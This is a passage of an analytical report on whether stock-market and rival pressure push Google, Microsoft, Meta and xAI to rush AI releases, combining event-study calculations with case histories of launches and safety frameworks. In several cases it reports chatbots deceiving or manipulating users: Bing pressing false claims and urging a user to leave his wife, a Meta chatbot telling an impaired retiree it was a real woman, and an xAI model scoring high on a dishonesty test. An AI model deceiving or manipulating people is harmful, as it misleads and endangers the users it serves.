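A Big Tech division doesn't have to find its own investors, so the stock market can put pressure on it only through the parent company's share price. Stein's model showed that this pressure can affect even a company with plenty of cash. Researchers can measure how share prices respond to AI news, but it is much harder to find out whether managers change a release in response.

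### How an event study works

An event study separates a share's reaction to a piece of news from the movement of the whole market. The researcher first looks at ordinary days before the news and measures how closely the share follows the market. *The Price of Permission* (2026), which uses a standard version of the method, takes the period from 250 to 30 trading days before the event. This gives an equation for the return to expect on any day:

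expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move, and is usually close to zero. β measures how much the share moves with the market. If β is 1.2, the share tends to fall by 1.2% when the market falls by 1%.

The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. Share prices also move for no obvious reason, so the researcher compares the abnormal return with the standard deviation of those movements, a measure of their usual size. By convention, an abnormal return of about two standard deviations or more is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one that large on only about one day in 20. If the news takes several days to spread, the researcher adds up the abnormal returns for those days.

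### The Bard error of February 2023

On 8 February 2023, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 7.68%, from $107.64 to $99.37, according to IOL's *Google's parent company loses more than $100 billion* (2023). The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 1.11% that day (Valetkevitch, 2023). Google had just introduced Bard, its rival to ChatGPT. A promotional video included an answer from Bard that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system.

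Suppose that α was zero, β was 1.2 and Alphabet's ordinary daily noise was 2%. These three values are illustrative, but the prices are real.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 1.2 × −1.11% | −1.33% |
| Abnormal return | −7.68% − (−1.33%) | −6.35% |
| Size compared with noise | 6.35 ÷ 2 | 3.2 times |

The fall is statistically significant, and would still be if the daily noise were 3%. The market's movement accounts for about a sixth of the $100 billion that Alphabet lost, leaving roughly $83 billion. The true remainder may be slightly higher because Alphabet was itself the biggest drag on the S&P 500 that day.

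The calculation doesn't show that the error caused the loss. *Improving Regression-based Event Study Analysis Using a Topological Machine-learning Method* (2019) describes a basic drawback of event studies: they detect an unusual return but can't explain it. Google also gave a presentation that day that failed to impress investors, according to Dawn. A day earlier, Microsoft had launched a version of its Bing search engine that used ChatGPT's technology. Alphabet opened at $102.05, so two-thirds of the day's loss had occurred by the start of regular trading. Daily prices can't show how much of the loss each piece of news caused.

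Fortune (2023) reported a week later that Microsoft's Bing demonstration also contained errors, but Microsoft's shares had no comparable one-day fall. Investors probably disliked the Bard error largely because it suggested that Google was behind. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by BusinessLive (2023), thought Google had rushed the announcement because it was scrambling to catch up. If so, the rush to please investors contributed to the error.

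### Reactions to mistakes, launches and spending

Big Tech shares have also moved sharply after visible mistakes, successful models and forecasts of spending on data centres. The last column below is a rough abnormal return, which assumes that each share normally moves one for one with the S&P 500.

| Date | Company and news | Share price | S&P 500 | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
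| 8 February 2023 | Alphabet: Bard error | −7.7% | −1.1% | −6.6 |
| 26 February 2024 | Alphabet: Gemini image errors | −4.4% | −0.4% | −4.0 |
| 25 April 2024 | Meta: higher spending forecast | −10.6% | −0.5% | −10.1 |
| 30 October 2025 | Meta: higher spending forecast | −11.3% | −1.0% | −10.3 |
| 19 November 2025 | Alphabet: day after Gemini 3 | +3.0% | +0.4% | +2.6 |
| 29 January 2026 | Meta: higher spending, fast-growing sales | +10.4% | −0.1% | +10.5 |
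| 29 January 2026 | Microsoft: higher spending, slower cloud growth | −10.0% | −0.1% | −9.9 |
| 5 February 2026 | Alphabet: plan to spend up to $185 billion | −0.6% | −1.2% | +0.7 |
| 15–17 July 2026 | Alphabet: Gemini delay and a rival's launch | −6.5% | −1.5% | −5.0 |

Gemini's image errors in February 2024 included pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour. Google stopped Gemini from making images of people on 22 February, and Alphabet's shares fell the following Monday. After Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, the shares rose for several days, including by about 6% on 24 November. Some of that rise may have come from other news, such as the disclosure a few days earlier that Warren Buffett's company had bought Alphabet shares.

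Investors seem to accept heavy spending on AI when they see sales growing. Meta's shares fell when its spending forecasts rose in April 2024 and October 2025, but jumped in January 2026 when it forecast up to $135 billion of spending alongside strong sales growth. When Alphabet announced a large spending plan a week later, its shares fell by less than the market, according to CBA Newsroom's *Wall Street ends sharply down as AI worries weigh* (2026). This pattern may create pressure to release models, because a model in testing adds to spending but not yet to sales.

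The clearest market reaction to a delay came in July 2026. Bloomberg reported on 16 July that Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had promised for June, was months behind schedule. Alphabet's shares closed 4.4% lower that day, according to StockStory's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) Stock Is Falling Today* (2026). Alphabet has about 12 billion shares, so its market value fell by almost $200 billion. But Google had delayed the model because it was disappointing at coding, as Babu reported for Reuters, not because it was dangerous.

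Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, released its Kimi K3 model on the same day as the Bloomberg report. Meta fell 5.2% in the two trading days to 17 July, although the report was only about Google, while Microsoft fell just 0.5%. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares share prices before and after R1's release. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) analyses many events together, which can sometimes separate the effects of overlapping events, but not those of two pieces of news that arrived on the same day.

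After Kimi K3's release, shares in listed independent labs fell much more than shares in Big Tech companies. Z.ai fell 35.1% and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, 17.1%, compared with 0.7% for Alibaba. Taboga suggests that the larger companies were better protected because they can earn money from AI through their other products and existing customers. The figures aren't adjusted for other news, including a wider fall in semiconductor shares, but they suggest that a rival's launch puts more market pressure on a listed independent lab than on a Big Tech company with an AI division.

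A parent company's other businesses can cause larger falls in its share price than a delayed AI model. Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading on 28 October 2026 (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). Its cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year, and its Gemini app had reached a billion users. But search revenue grew more slowly than some analysts expected, and earnings were $2.12 a share instead of the forecast $3.01. Losses on investments explained only 55 cents of the 89-cent shortfall.

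### Studies of many announcements

Single cases can be cherry-picked, so studies of many announcements are a useful check, but few of them measure the effect on the companies that build frontier models. Terada (2025), in *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?*, found that ChatGPT's release had no statistically significant effect on the shares of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta or Microsoft. Microsoft's investments in OpenAI didn't move its shares significantly either. But Microsoft's shares gained when it added OpenAI's technology to Bing and its Edge browser, and Apple's gained when it added the technology to the iPhone's operating system.

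Terada's results suggest that investors reward products more than distant promises, which would favour an early launch. But the lack of a reaction to ChatGPT may mean only that investors needed time to see its importance. An event study that covers only the first few days can miss a slow reaction. Taboga notes a similar lag in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model on the 20th and share prices moved mainly between the 24th and the 27th.

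Most other studies compare companies that might gain from using AI with companies that might not:

- Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values*, compared firms by how much of their employees' work generative AI could affect. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the most exposed firms beat the least exposed by 0.44% a day.
- Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used data on AI use from January 2024 to April 2026. Around releases by frontier labs, firms whose shares tended to rise with AI use beat those at the other extreme by 1.7% over five days, or 0.9% after adjustment for other known influences on returns.
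- Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that US firms highly exposed to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to less exposed firms when DeepSeek released its model.

These results show that a new model can change the value of companies that use AI, but they do not show that its developer gains by releasing it sooner. Investors also do not welcome every AI announcement. After 526 announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024, the companies' shares fell by an average of 0.18% over three days.

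### Delays for safety and missing safety reports

Investors have punished companies both for falling behind and for visible mistakes. This encourages managers to launch, but also to test more. But extra testing protects the share price only from faults that investors are likely to notice, such as a wrong answer in an advertisement.

There is no clear case of a listed company's shares falling because it delayed a frontier model for safety. The closest case is Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026. Google gave the model first to a limited group of cybersecurity specialists and made other customers wait for more safeguards. *Alphabet Slips After Gemini 4 Argon Launch as Tech Sector Rises* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares were down about 2% during trading the next day, while a fund of technology shares was up 1%. Moadel thought the restricted launch partly explained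 the fall, because it delayed potential revenue from Argon.

That is weak evidence of a penalty for caution. A gap of three percentage points is only one and a half times the 2% daily noise assumed in the Bard example, so it could easily be chance. The price was also taken in the middle of the day, and investors may have been unimpressed by the model.

Microsoft offers a small example in the other direction. In June 2024 it postponed Recall, a Windows feature that regularly took pictures of a user's screen and used AI to search them, after researchers found serious security problems. Microsoft's shares barely moved the next day. But Recall mattered much less to Microsoft than a flagship model would, and investors already knew about the problems.

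The loss after the Gemini 3.5 Pro report doesn't show how much a safety delay would cost a company. Investors learned that the model would be late and that it was worse than Google had hoped, and the second may have mattered more. If a company delayed a model because it was dangerously capable, investors would learn instead that the model was strong. Investors still wanted to fund OpenAI after it slowed work on Astra, so they might tolerate a similar delay at a listed company.

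There is also no known case of shares falling because a company skipped a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a system card, and reporters pointed this out in early April. But the S&P 500 fell almost 5% on 3 April because of new US tariffs, so a small market reaction to the missing card would have been impossible to detect.

Investors do respond to some security failures once companies disclose them. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025) found an average share price fall of 3.07% across 54 incidents, with no significant difference between technology firms and others. This simple average doesn't subtract the market's movement.

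Investors may not notice harm to people outside the company. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the official filings that the companies involved made to investors. The filings covered failures of AI systems far more often than harms to society, and disclosure seemed to catch up with incidents only where someone could hold the company to account. The comparison doesn't include share prices, but investors are unlikely to punish a company for a risk that neither appears in its accounts nor threatens to cost it money.

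### Do managers act on the share price?

A fall in the share price pushes a company to release models only if its managers expect the fall and care about it. The best public evidence that they do comes from Alphabet's call with investors on 22 July 2026, six days after the Gemini report. *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race* (Sophia and Cai) reports that analysts from JPMorgan and Barclays questioned Google's slow releases. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told them that the plan for Gemini 4 included new models "almost at a monthly cadence".

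Pichai clearly felt a need to reassure investors about speed. But he may have been describing a plan that Google already had, and his promise on the call isn't evidence that Google shortened its testing. Google released several smaller models in the days before the call, which fits the prediction that Big Tech companies hurry when results are due, but it may also have been responding to Kimi K3. Google still kept Gemini 3.5 Pro in testing with partners, even though the model's delay had worried investors.

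Visible mistakes can also change how a company behaves. After the Bard error, Google told reporters that the episode showed the importance of rigorous testing. After the image errors, it suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people for about six months. Investors' reaction can't explain why Google first suspended the feature, though, because the shares fell afterward.

An internal email from another part of Google shows how the share price can become a factor in a product decision. In May 2019 Jerry Dischler, a senior advertising executive, asked colleagues for quick changes that would bring in more revenue that quarter, warning that missing Wall Street's expectations would hurt the share price and employees' morale. The email became evidence in the US government's antitrust case against Google. It concerned search advertising, and no public message shows anyone making a similar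 argument for shortening an AI safety test.

Executive pay gives managers a personal reason to care about the share price. In December 2022 Alphabet gave Pichai a large share award, part of which depended on how Alphabet's shares performed compared with those of other large US companies. The award encouraged him to raise the share price, but not necessarily by launching models sooner. Boards can also use pay to encourage caution. After serious security failures, Microsoft roughly halved chief executive Satya Nadella's cash bonus for the 2024 financial year, at his request, to about $5 million. But his total pay was still about $79 million, most of it in shares.

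Founders with enough votes can ignore a fall in the share price. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half at Alphabet. In April 2024 Zuckerberg warned investors that Meta's shares had often been volatile while the company was building products that didn't yet earn money. The shares then fell by more than 10%, and Meta kept increasing its spending.

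Voting control doesn't remove the pressure completely, because founders own many shares and pay employees partly in shares. Meta's shares fell by about a quarter on 27 October 2022, after years of expensive work on virtual reality. Two weeks later Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs and trimmed the company's planned spending, although no shareholder could have forced him to. Microsoft has no controlling founder, so Nadella would need support from the board, and eventually from shareholders, to hold back an important model while the share price fell.

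## Does cash from other businesses relieve the pressure on a Big Tech division?

Google, Microsoft and Meta have all launched AI products over internal objections or without an agreed review, even though none of them needs revenue from its next AI model to pay its staff. They earn tens of billions of dollars a year from products such as search advertising, office software and social networks, which should give their AI divisions more room to refuse a release than an independent lab has. In the best-documented of these launches, the people involved blamed rivals or the pursuit of more users, and none blamed a shortage of money.

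### Why an incumbent might wait

A Big Tech division's survival doesn't depend on one launch, but an independent lab may have to explain a two-month delay to investors who are deciding whether to fund it.

The parent also has more to lose from a bad model. Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* (January 2023) argued that failures such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users tricked into repeating racist statements in 2016, had made the tech giants reluctant to release their most advanced AI. Start-ups had much less money and reputation at risk. Axios thought this explained why OpenAI, rather than Google or Meta, started the AI boom with ChatGPT. Shavell's theory of judgment-proof firms also predicts that firms with fewer assets to lose will take less care.

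Large companies have also learned how severely regulators can punish them. In 2019 Facebook (now Meta) agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion over its handling of personal data, and to review the privacy risks of new products before launch. A company with that history already employs people to look for risks, and its executives know that ignoring their warnings can lead to penalties.

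### Why the cash might not help

An AI division can face pressure to release products quickly even when its parent company has plenty of cash. The manager of a search engine or messaging app may want an AI feature by a certain date and may be judged on how many people use it. Safety staff often work in a separate department, several levels below the executive who settles their disputes with the product team.

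A rival can also threaten the business that supplies the cash, a risk that a start-up with no sales doesn't face. Google earned about $162 billion in revenue from search advertising in 2022. If each week without an answer to ChatGPT had permanently cost it 0.1% of that revenue, a fraction invented for illustration, every week of delay would have lost Google $162 million a year.

Before a rival appears, income from existing businesses gives a company a reason to delay a new product that might replace them. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less than a newcomer from a new product, because some of the new sales replace the monopolist's old ones. A chatbot that answered questions without showing advertisements might have cost Google money even if it had worked perfectly. Once another company offers such a chatbot, holding back no longer protects the old sales.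 An incumbent's caution is therefore better evidence of concern for safety if it continues after a rival has launched.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google presented its chatbot LaMDA in May 2021, 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but let only limited groups of outsiders try it. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had similar technology but that a mistake would harm it more, because people have to trust its answers. Newsio (2022) reported that billions of people used Google's search engine, while ChatGPT had just passed a million users. Gizmodo described the executives as worried about damage to the brand.

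The executives' answer is almost exactly the argument that incumbents can wait, and Google had waited until then. Employees later said that the company also had an ethical reason, because it was wary of the technology's power and of building it into search, according to The Star's *Google's rush to win in AI led to ethical lapses, employees say* (2023). But the executives were also defending themselves to staff who thought they had been too slow, and a chatbot might have hurt Google's advertising.

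Google's caution weakened within weeks. Managers declared a "code red" and moved several departments onto new AI products, according to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*. In January 2023, the New York Times described an internal presentation that showed Pichai trying to speed up product reviews. Google created a fast track called the "Green Lane", which pushed the staff who check AI for fairness and ethics to approve products faster. It also planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept.

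Google was about as rich in January as it had been in November, so a change in its funding can't explain the new policy. ChatGPT's success can explain it, because it made delay look more damaging. It may also have persuaded Google's leaders that the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes, which would have made an early launch look less risky.

Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. Employees had tried it beforehand. One called it "a pathological liar", another wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and a third wrote that its scuba diving tips could kill someone. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, draws on accounts from 18 current and former workers, who said that Google gave lower priority to its ethical commitments to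 keep up with competitors.

In 2021 Google promised to double the team that studied AI ethics. By 2023, managers were telling its members "not to get in the way" of new AI tools, according to Digital Trends. In February of that year, a worker begged colleagues on an internal message board not to launch Bard, and scores of them agreed. The next month, Google's AI governance lead overruled a risk evaluation of the chatbot. The lead told Bloomberg that senior leaders had then reviewed the risks and approved a limited, experimental launch. A former employee later alleged to Fox Business that the reviewers had called the product unsafe and that the lead had edited their answers, but that claim rests on one anonymous source.

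Google did less than its reviewers advised, apparently to save time, so this counts as cutting a safety corner. The workers said Google did this because of a rival. Some of them may have resented losing influence, but the pre-launch presentation about faster reviews supports their account. Google did limit the danger somewhat by labelling Bard an experiment and starting with a waiting list in two countries.

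### The late Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

On 25 March 2025, Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, for free. It did not publish a model card with the release. Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break promises Google had made at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the company considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI.

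Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a longer report with specific test results on 28 April. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of violating the commitments it signed at the 2024 summit (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The lawmakers asked for a firm timetable for future safety reports. The company told TIME that it was keeping all its public commitments and that its testers included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. But it acknowledged that the institute had received the model only after the release.

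No witness or internal document has publicly explained the missing card. Google could easily afford to write one, so a lack of cash can't be the reason. Waiting for the card would have meant holding back a model that Google believed was the best available, which would have hurt any lab. Google may also have given the card a low priority because it had apparently done many of the tests already. OpenAI took almost three months to publish a system card for GPT-4o, so Google's delay doesn't make Big Tech look worse than independent labs on this point.

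### Microsoft and the Bing chatbot

Microsoft had set up a safeguard against hasty releases before the race began. From 2021, it and OpenAI shared a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft has said the board reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without waiting for the board's approval. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal memos. Microsoft had confirmed part of the story in 2024, after first denying it. It described the test as small and said that the board had approved it afterwards.

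This is a rare case in which an independent lab and a Big Tech company judged the same model at the same time, and the richer company was less careful. OpenAI may have had other reasons to object, such as wanting to introduce GPT-4 itself. None of the published accounts explains why Microsoft went ahead. Its product team could have skipped the board because it was in a hurry or because it didn't think a small test needed approval.

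Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023. In long conversations, the chatbot insisted that false statements were true and tried to persuade one user to leave his wife. Microsoft had been publicly testing a chatbot called Sydney in India since November, and users there had already seen similar behaviour, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Soon after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. It could have set that limit before the launch if it had acted on the reports from India.

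The new Bing ran on GPT-4 for five weeks before OpenAI announced the model (Fortune, 2023), so people were using GPT-4 before OpenAI published the model's system card. Microsoft (2023) released its own account of the safety work on Bing in April, two months after the launch.

In an internal email in March 2023, Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about problems the company could fix after a launch. He argued that the first company to introduce a new kind of product wins in the long term, and that the difference is sometimes "measured in weeks". The New York Times saw the email and interviewed 15 current and former employees of Microsoft and Google, who described a greater willingness to take risks after ChatGPT. That same month, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reported the loss of staff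 who might have argued for waiting.

Schillace's reason was the race to be first, and he gave it during that race. But he wrote after Bing's launch and about AI in general, so the email doesn't prove why Microsoft launched when it did. Unlike Google, Microsoft also had only a small share of the search market, so it had few users to lose and might gain many. A rich parent company can survive a disaster, but it may see little danger in taking risks with one of its smaller products.

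### Meta's chatbots and teenagers

While start-ups sold companion chatbots that produced sexual content, Meta at first set strict limits to suit a business that depends on advertisers and users of all ages. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) describes how Meta loosened those limits. At a hacking conference in 2023, contestants found Meta's chatbot much harder to manipulate than its rivals, but also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset that the team was being too cautious. Meta went on to allow romantic role-play, although employees warned that children would be able to use it.

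In autumn 2024 Zuckerberg complained again about strict limits on the chatbots. Employees recalled him saying, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this". He first rejected a proposal to restrict companion chatbots to older teenagers. After more senior executives joined the objectors, he agreed to keep users registered as teenagers away from chatbots that other users had created. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards.

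In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which permitted the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* says that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was real, removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and called them errors that contradicted its policies. The people responsible for checking the rules had approved them, which is some evidence against the idea that safety staff are simply too far from the decision.

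*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reports that, according to current and former employees, the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on getting people to use the chatbots more. The article describes how Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man whose mind had declined after a stroke, fell in March 2025 on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was a real woman. He died three days later. Alison Lee, a former researcher in the Responsible AI unit that Meta dissolved in late 2023, linked the design of such products to the business model of social media companies, which earn more advertising revenue when people stay longer.

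In internal messages from January 2024, filed in a New Mexico lawsuit, Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that posed as minors, and the company's global safety head agreed. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the managers of the AI products had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. The filing contains no messages written by Zuckerberg, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

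Meta's spokesman said the state had chosen its documents selectively. In posts collected in Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026), he pointed out that one message described Zuckerberg as wanting to block sexually explicit conversations with young people. That is a fair objection to the Reuters headline, but it doesn't address the employee's message about parental controls.

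According to the accounts, Meta loosened the rules because of its rivals and because it wanted more engagement, and employees' warnings meant it knew the risks. Zuckerberg could have waited, since Meta's profits gave him plenty of money and his majority of the votes meant that no shareholder could have stopped him. Advertising seems to have made Meta more cautious when it worried about its advertisers, and then more willing to take risks when it worried about losing people's attention. Meta's other business therefore paid for the chatbots and also influenced how managers wanted people to use them.

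Meta's long experience with regulators had not prevented the problem, and outside pressure then forced much of the correction. In September 2025 the FTC began an inquiry into seven companies, including Meta, over the safety of children who talk to companion chatbots. Fortune (2026) reports that this pressure led Meta to add parental controls and, in January 2026, to suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters.

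### Llama 4 and Meta's new safety framework

Meta was not honest about Llama 4's performance when it released the model in April 2025, but there is no public evidence that it shortened its safety tests. The company had entered a special version of the model in a public ranking where people vote for the answers they prefer. LMArena, which runs the ranking, said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "customized" to please voters (The Decoder, 2025). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved (as reported by The Decoder). A lack of cash is not given as a cause in either source. The episode suggests that a model's ranking matters a great deal inside a company even when it doesn't need the model's revenue.

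A year later Meta became more open about its safety work. When it launched its next flagship model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, it replaced its safety framework with a longer one. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains that the new framework covers the risk of losing control of a model, as well as the chemical, biological and cybersecurity risks covered by the old one. Meta also introduced public reports on each frontier model's tests and the reasons for its release. In the first, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risks acceptable.

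Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* puts the Chief AI Officer, who supervises a Director of Alignment and Risk, in charge of approving releases. This brings the safety staff closer to the decision than before. But the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also leads the development of Meta's models, so he is responsible for both their success and their safety. The framework also covers only catastrophic risks, so it would not have applied to the rules on romantic chatbots.

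Meta has since applied the framework to a more dangerous model, Muse Spark 1.1, which in July 2026 reached the "high risk" threshold before Meta added safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta (2026) released it after concluding that the safeguards had reduced every risk to "moderate or lower". The release followed the framework, but Meta wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and made the decision itself. Meta's wealth is not a good explanation for the improvement, because Meta was already rich when it published less. A California law that took effect in January 2026 is probably part of the reason, since it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models.

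### The reasons people gave

| Episode | Reason that witnesses or internal documents give | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Google launches Bard, March 2023 | A rival | A limited experiment that senior leaders approved |
| Google publishes the Gemini 2.5 Pro card late, 2025 | None; neglect or launch timing could explain it | The release was "experimental" |
| Microsoft tests GPT-4 in India, late 2022 | None | A small test that the board approved later |
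| Microsoft launches the Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Being first, in an email from the month after the launch | None for the known faults |
| Meta loosens its chatbot rules, 2023–25 | Rivals and engagement | The rules on children were errors; Zuckerberg did not resist safeguards |
| Meta enters a special Llama 4 in a ranking, April 2025 | A higher score | LMArena said Meta had read its policy differently |

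None of the reasons in the table is a shortage of cash, and no document shows a manager shortening a safety test to meet a quarterly target. No fixed product deadline appears either, although Google's faster reviews and Schillace's talk of weeks come close. Journalists may have found more about pressure from rivals because they were already writing about a race. Still, one wouldn't expect a cash shortage to be a reason at rich companies, whose money seems to have removed the fear of running out of funds but not the fear of losing users.

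### Products that incumbents held back

Large companies have also withheld or withdrawn AI products many times. In November 2022, Meta took down Galactica, a model for writing scientific text, three days after launching it because it produced convincing nonsense. In June 2023, Meta declined to release Voicebox, which could imitate a person's voice from a short recording, because of the risk of misuse. Microsoft postponed its Recall feature in June 2024, around the time Google reportedly cut the number of AI summaries in its search results. Axios' *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream* (2024) attributed Microsoft's and Google's problems to flaws they already knew about.

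Most of these retreats, like Microsoft's five-turn limit and Meta's suspension of AI characters for teenagers, came after outsiders complained. They show that a rich company can afford to withdraw a product quickly, and that it responds when the damage becomes visible. They are weaker evidence of whether it will test thoroughly before a launch. Meta's decision not to release Voicebox is better evidence of care, although no large Meta business depended on it.

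Google's restricted launch of Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026 is the strongest evidence that income from other businesses relieves the pressure on incumbents. Google made most customers wait for more safeguards, even though Argon was a flagship model and rivals were selling strong models of their own. But two independent labs had already shown comparable caution because of similar dangers. Anthropic had limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had slowed its work on Astra. Google therefore had less reason to fear that waiting would leave it alone at a disadvantage.

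## What happens when one wealthy founder pays for the lab?

A wealthy founder can fund a lab without raising money from investors or depending on a Big Tech parent's quarterly results. The founder can then hold a model back for six months without anyone's permission. But this also means there are no investors or directors who might object if the founder wants to release a model too early, so safety depends mostly on one person's priorities.

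### Why founder-funded labs should differ from each other

Suppose the people who might run AI labs disagree about how long to test a model. On average they want six weeks, with a standard deviation of four weeks. If one founder decides at each lab, the standard deviation of testing times across labs will also be four weeks. If five people with independent views decide at each lab, and they settle on the average of those views, it falls to 4/√5, or about 1.8 weeks. Colleagues often think alike, so the reduction is probably smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between their views, the standard deviation is about 3.1 weeks.

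The average lab tests for six weeks in every case. The theory therefore predicts that founder-funded labs will vary more in how careful they are, but not that they will be less careful on average. It also predicts sudden changes, because a founder can leave, run short of money or lose interest, whereas an independent lab that loses one investor can usually look for another.

### How Musk paid for xAI

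Musk was never xAI's only funder. After its launch in July 2023, the company raised $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December and $20 billion in January 2026, mostly from outside investors. Musk's company SpaceX reportedly agreed to invest $2 billion in 2025. Shareholders of Tesla, which he also runs, voted that November on whether to invest in xAI, but so many abstained that the proposal fell short of a majority. Tesla announced a $2 billion investment two months later.

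xAI bought Musk's social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both as deals between companies "under common control", so Musk was in charge of the buyer and the seller each time. xAI's legal form was also easy to change. It began as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation, but dropped that status by May 2024 without announcing it, as CNBC reported more than a year later.

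xAI needed far more money than it earned. Together, xAI and X lost $1.56 billion on revenue of $2.62 billion in 2024, and $6.4 billion on $3.2 billion in 2025, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). Capital spending in 2025 was $12.7 billion, about four times revenue. So xAI still had to raise money, contrary to the theory that a wealthy founder frees a lab from fundraising, although Musk's name made it easier.

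The merger gave xAI a parent with a profitable business. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* concludes that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is in effect subsidising xAI. But SpaceX as a whole was losing money, and its cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. The parent company of Google's AI division is in a much stronger financial position.

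### A late safety framework, broken within a week

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other labs promised to publish safety frameworks. xAI released an eight-page draft in February 2025 (512 Pixels, *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*). According to Gallagher, the draft consisted largely of placeholders (*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). xAI then missed its own deadline of 10 May for the final version (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*).

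The framework that xAI (2025) finally published on 20 August set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to be dishonest in less than half of cases on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when it is pressured to lie. It also had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

Six days later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI wrote in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) that this was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But the framework made no exception for coding models, and xAI acknowledged in the card that people could use this one for general chat. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control may be greater with a model that carries out tasks by itself.

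Drew reported the release as a violation in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, and it counts as one under the framework's plain wording. xAI deserves some credit for publishing the figure that exposed the violation. No public evidence shows whether xAI released the model to save time, to save money or because its managers thought the test didn't matter. Its later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit.

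| Date | Policy | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Draft | None for existing models |
| 20 August 2025 | First full framework | Under 50% dishonesty on MASK; under 5% of restricted questions answered |
| 30 December 2025 | Revised framework | The same two limits |
| 30 June 2026 | New framework | "Acceptable" risk, with no published numbers |

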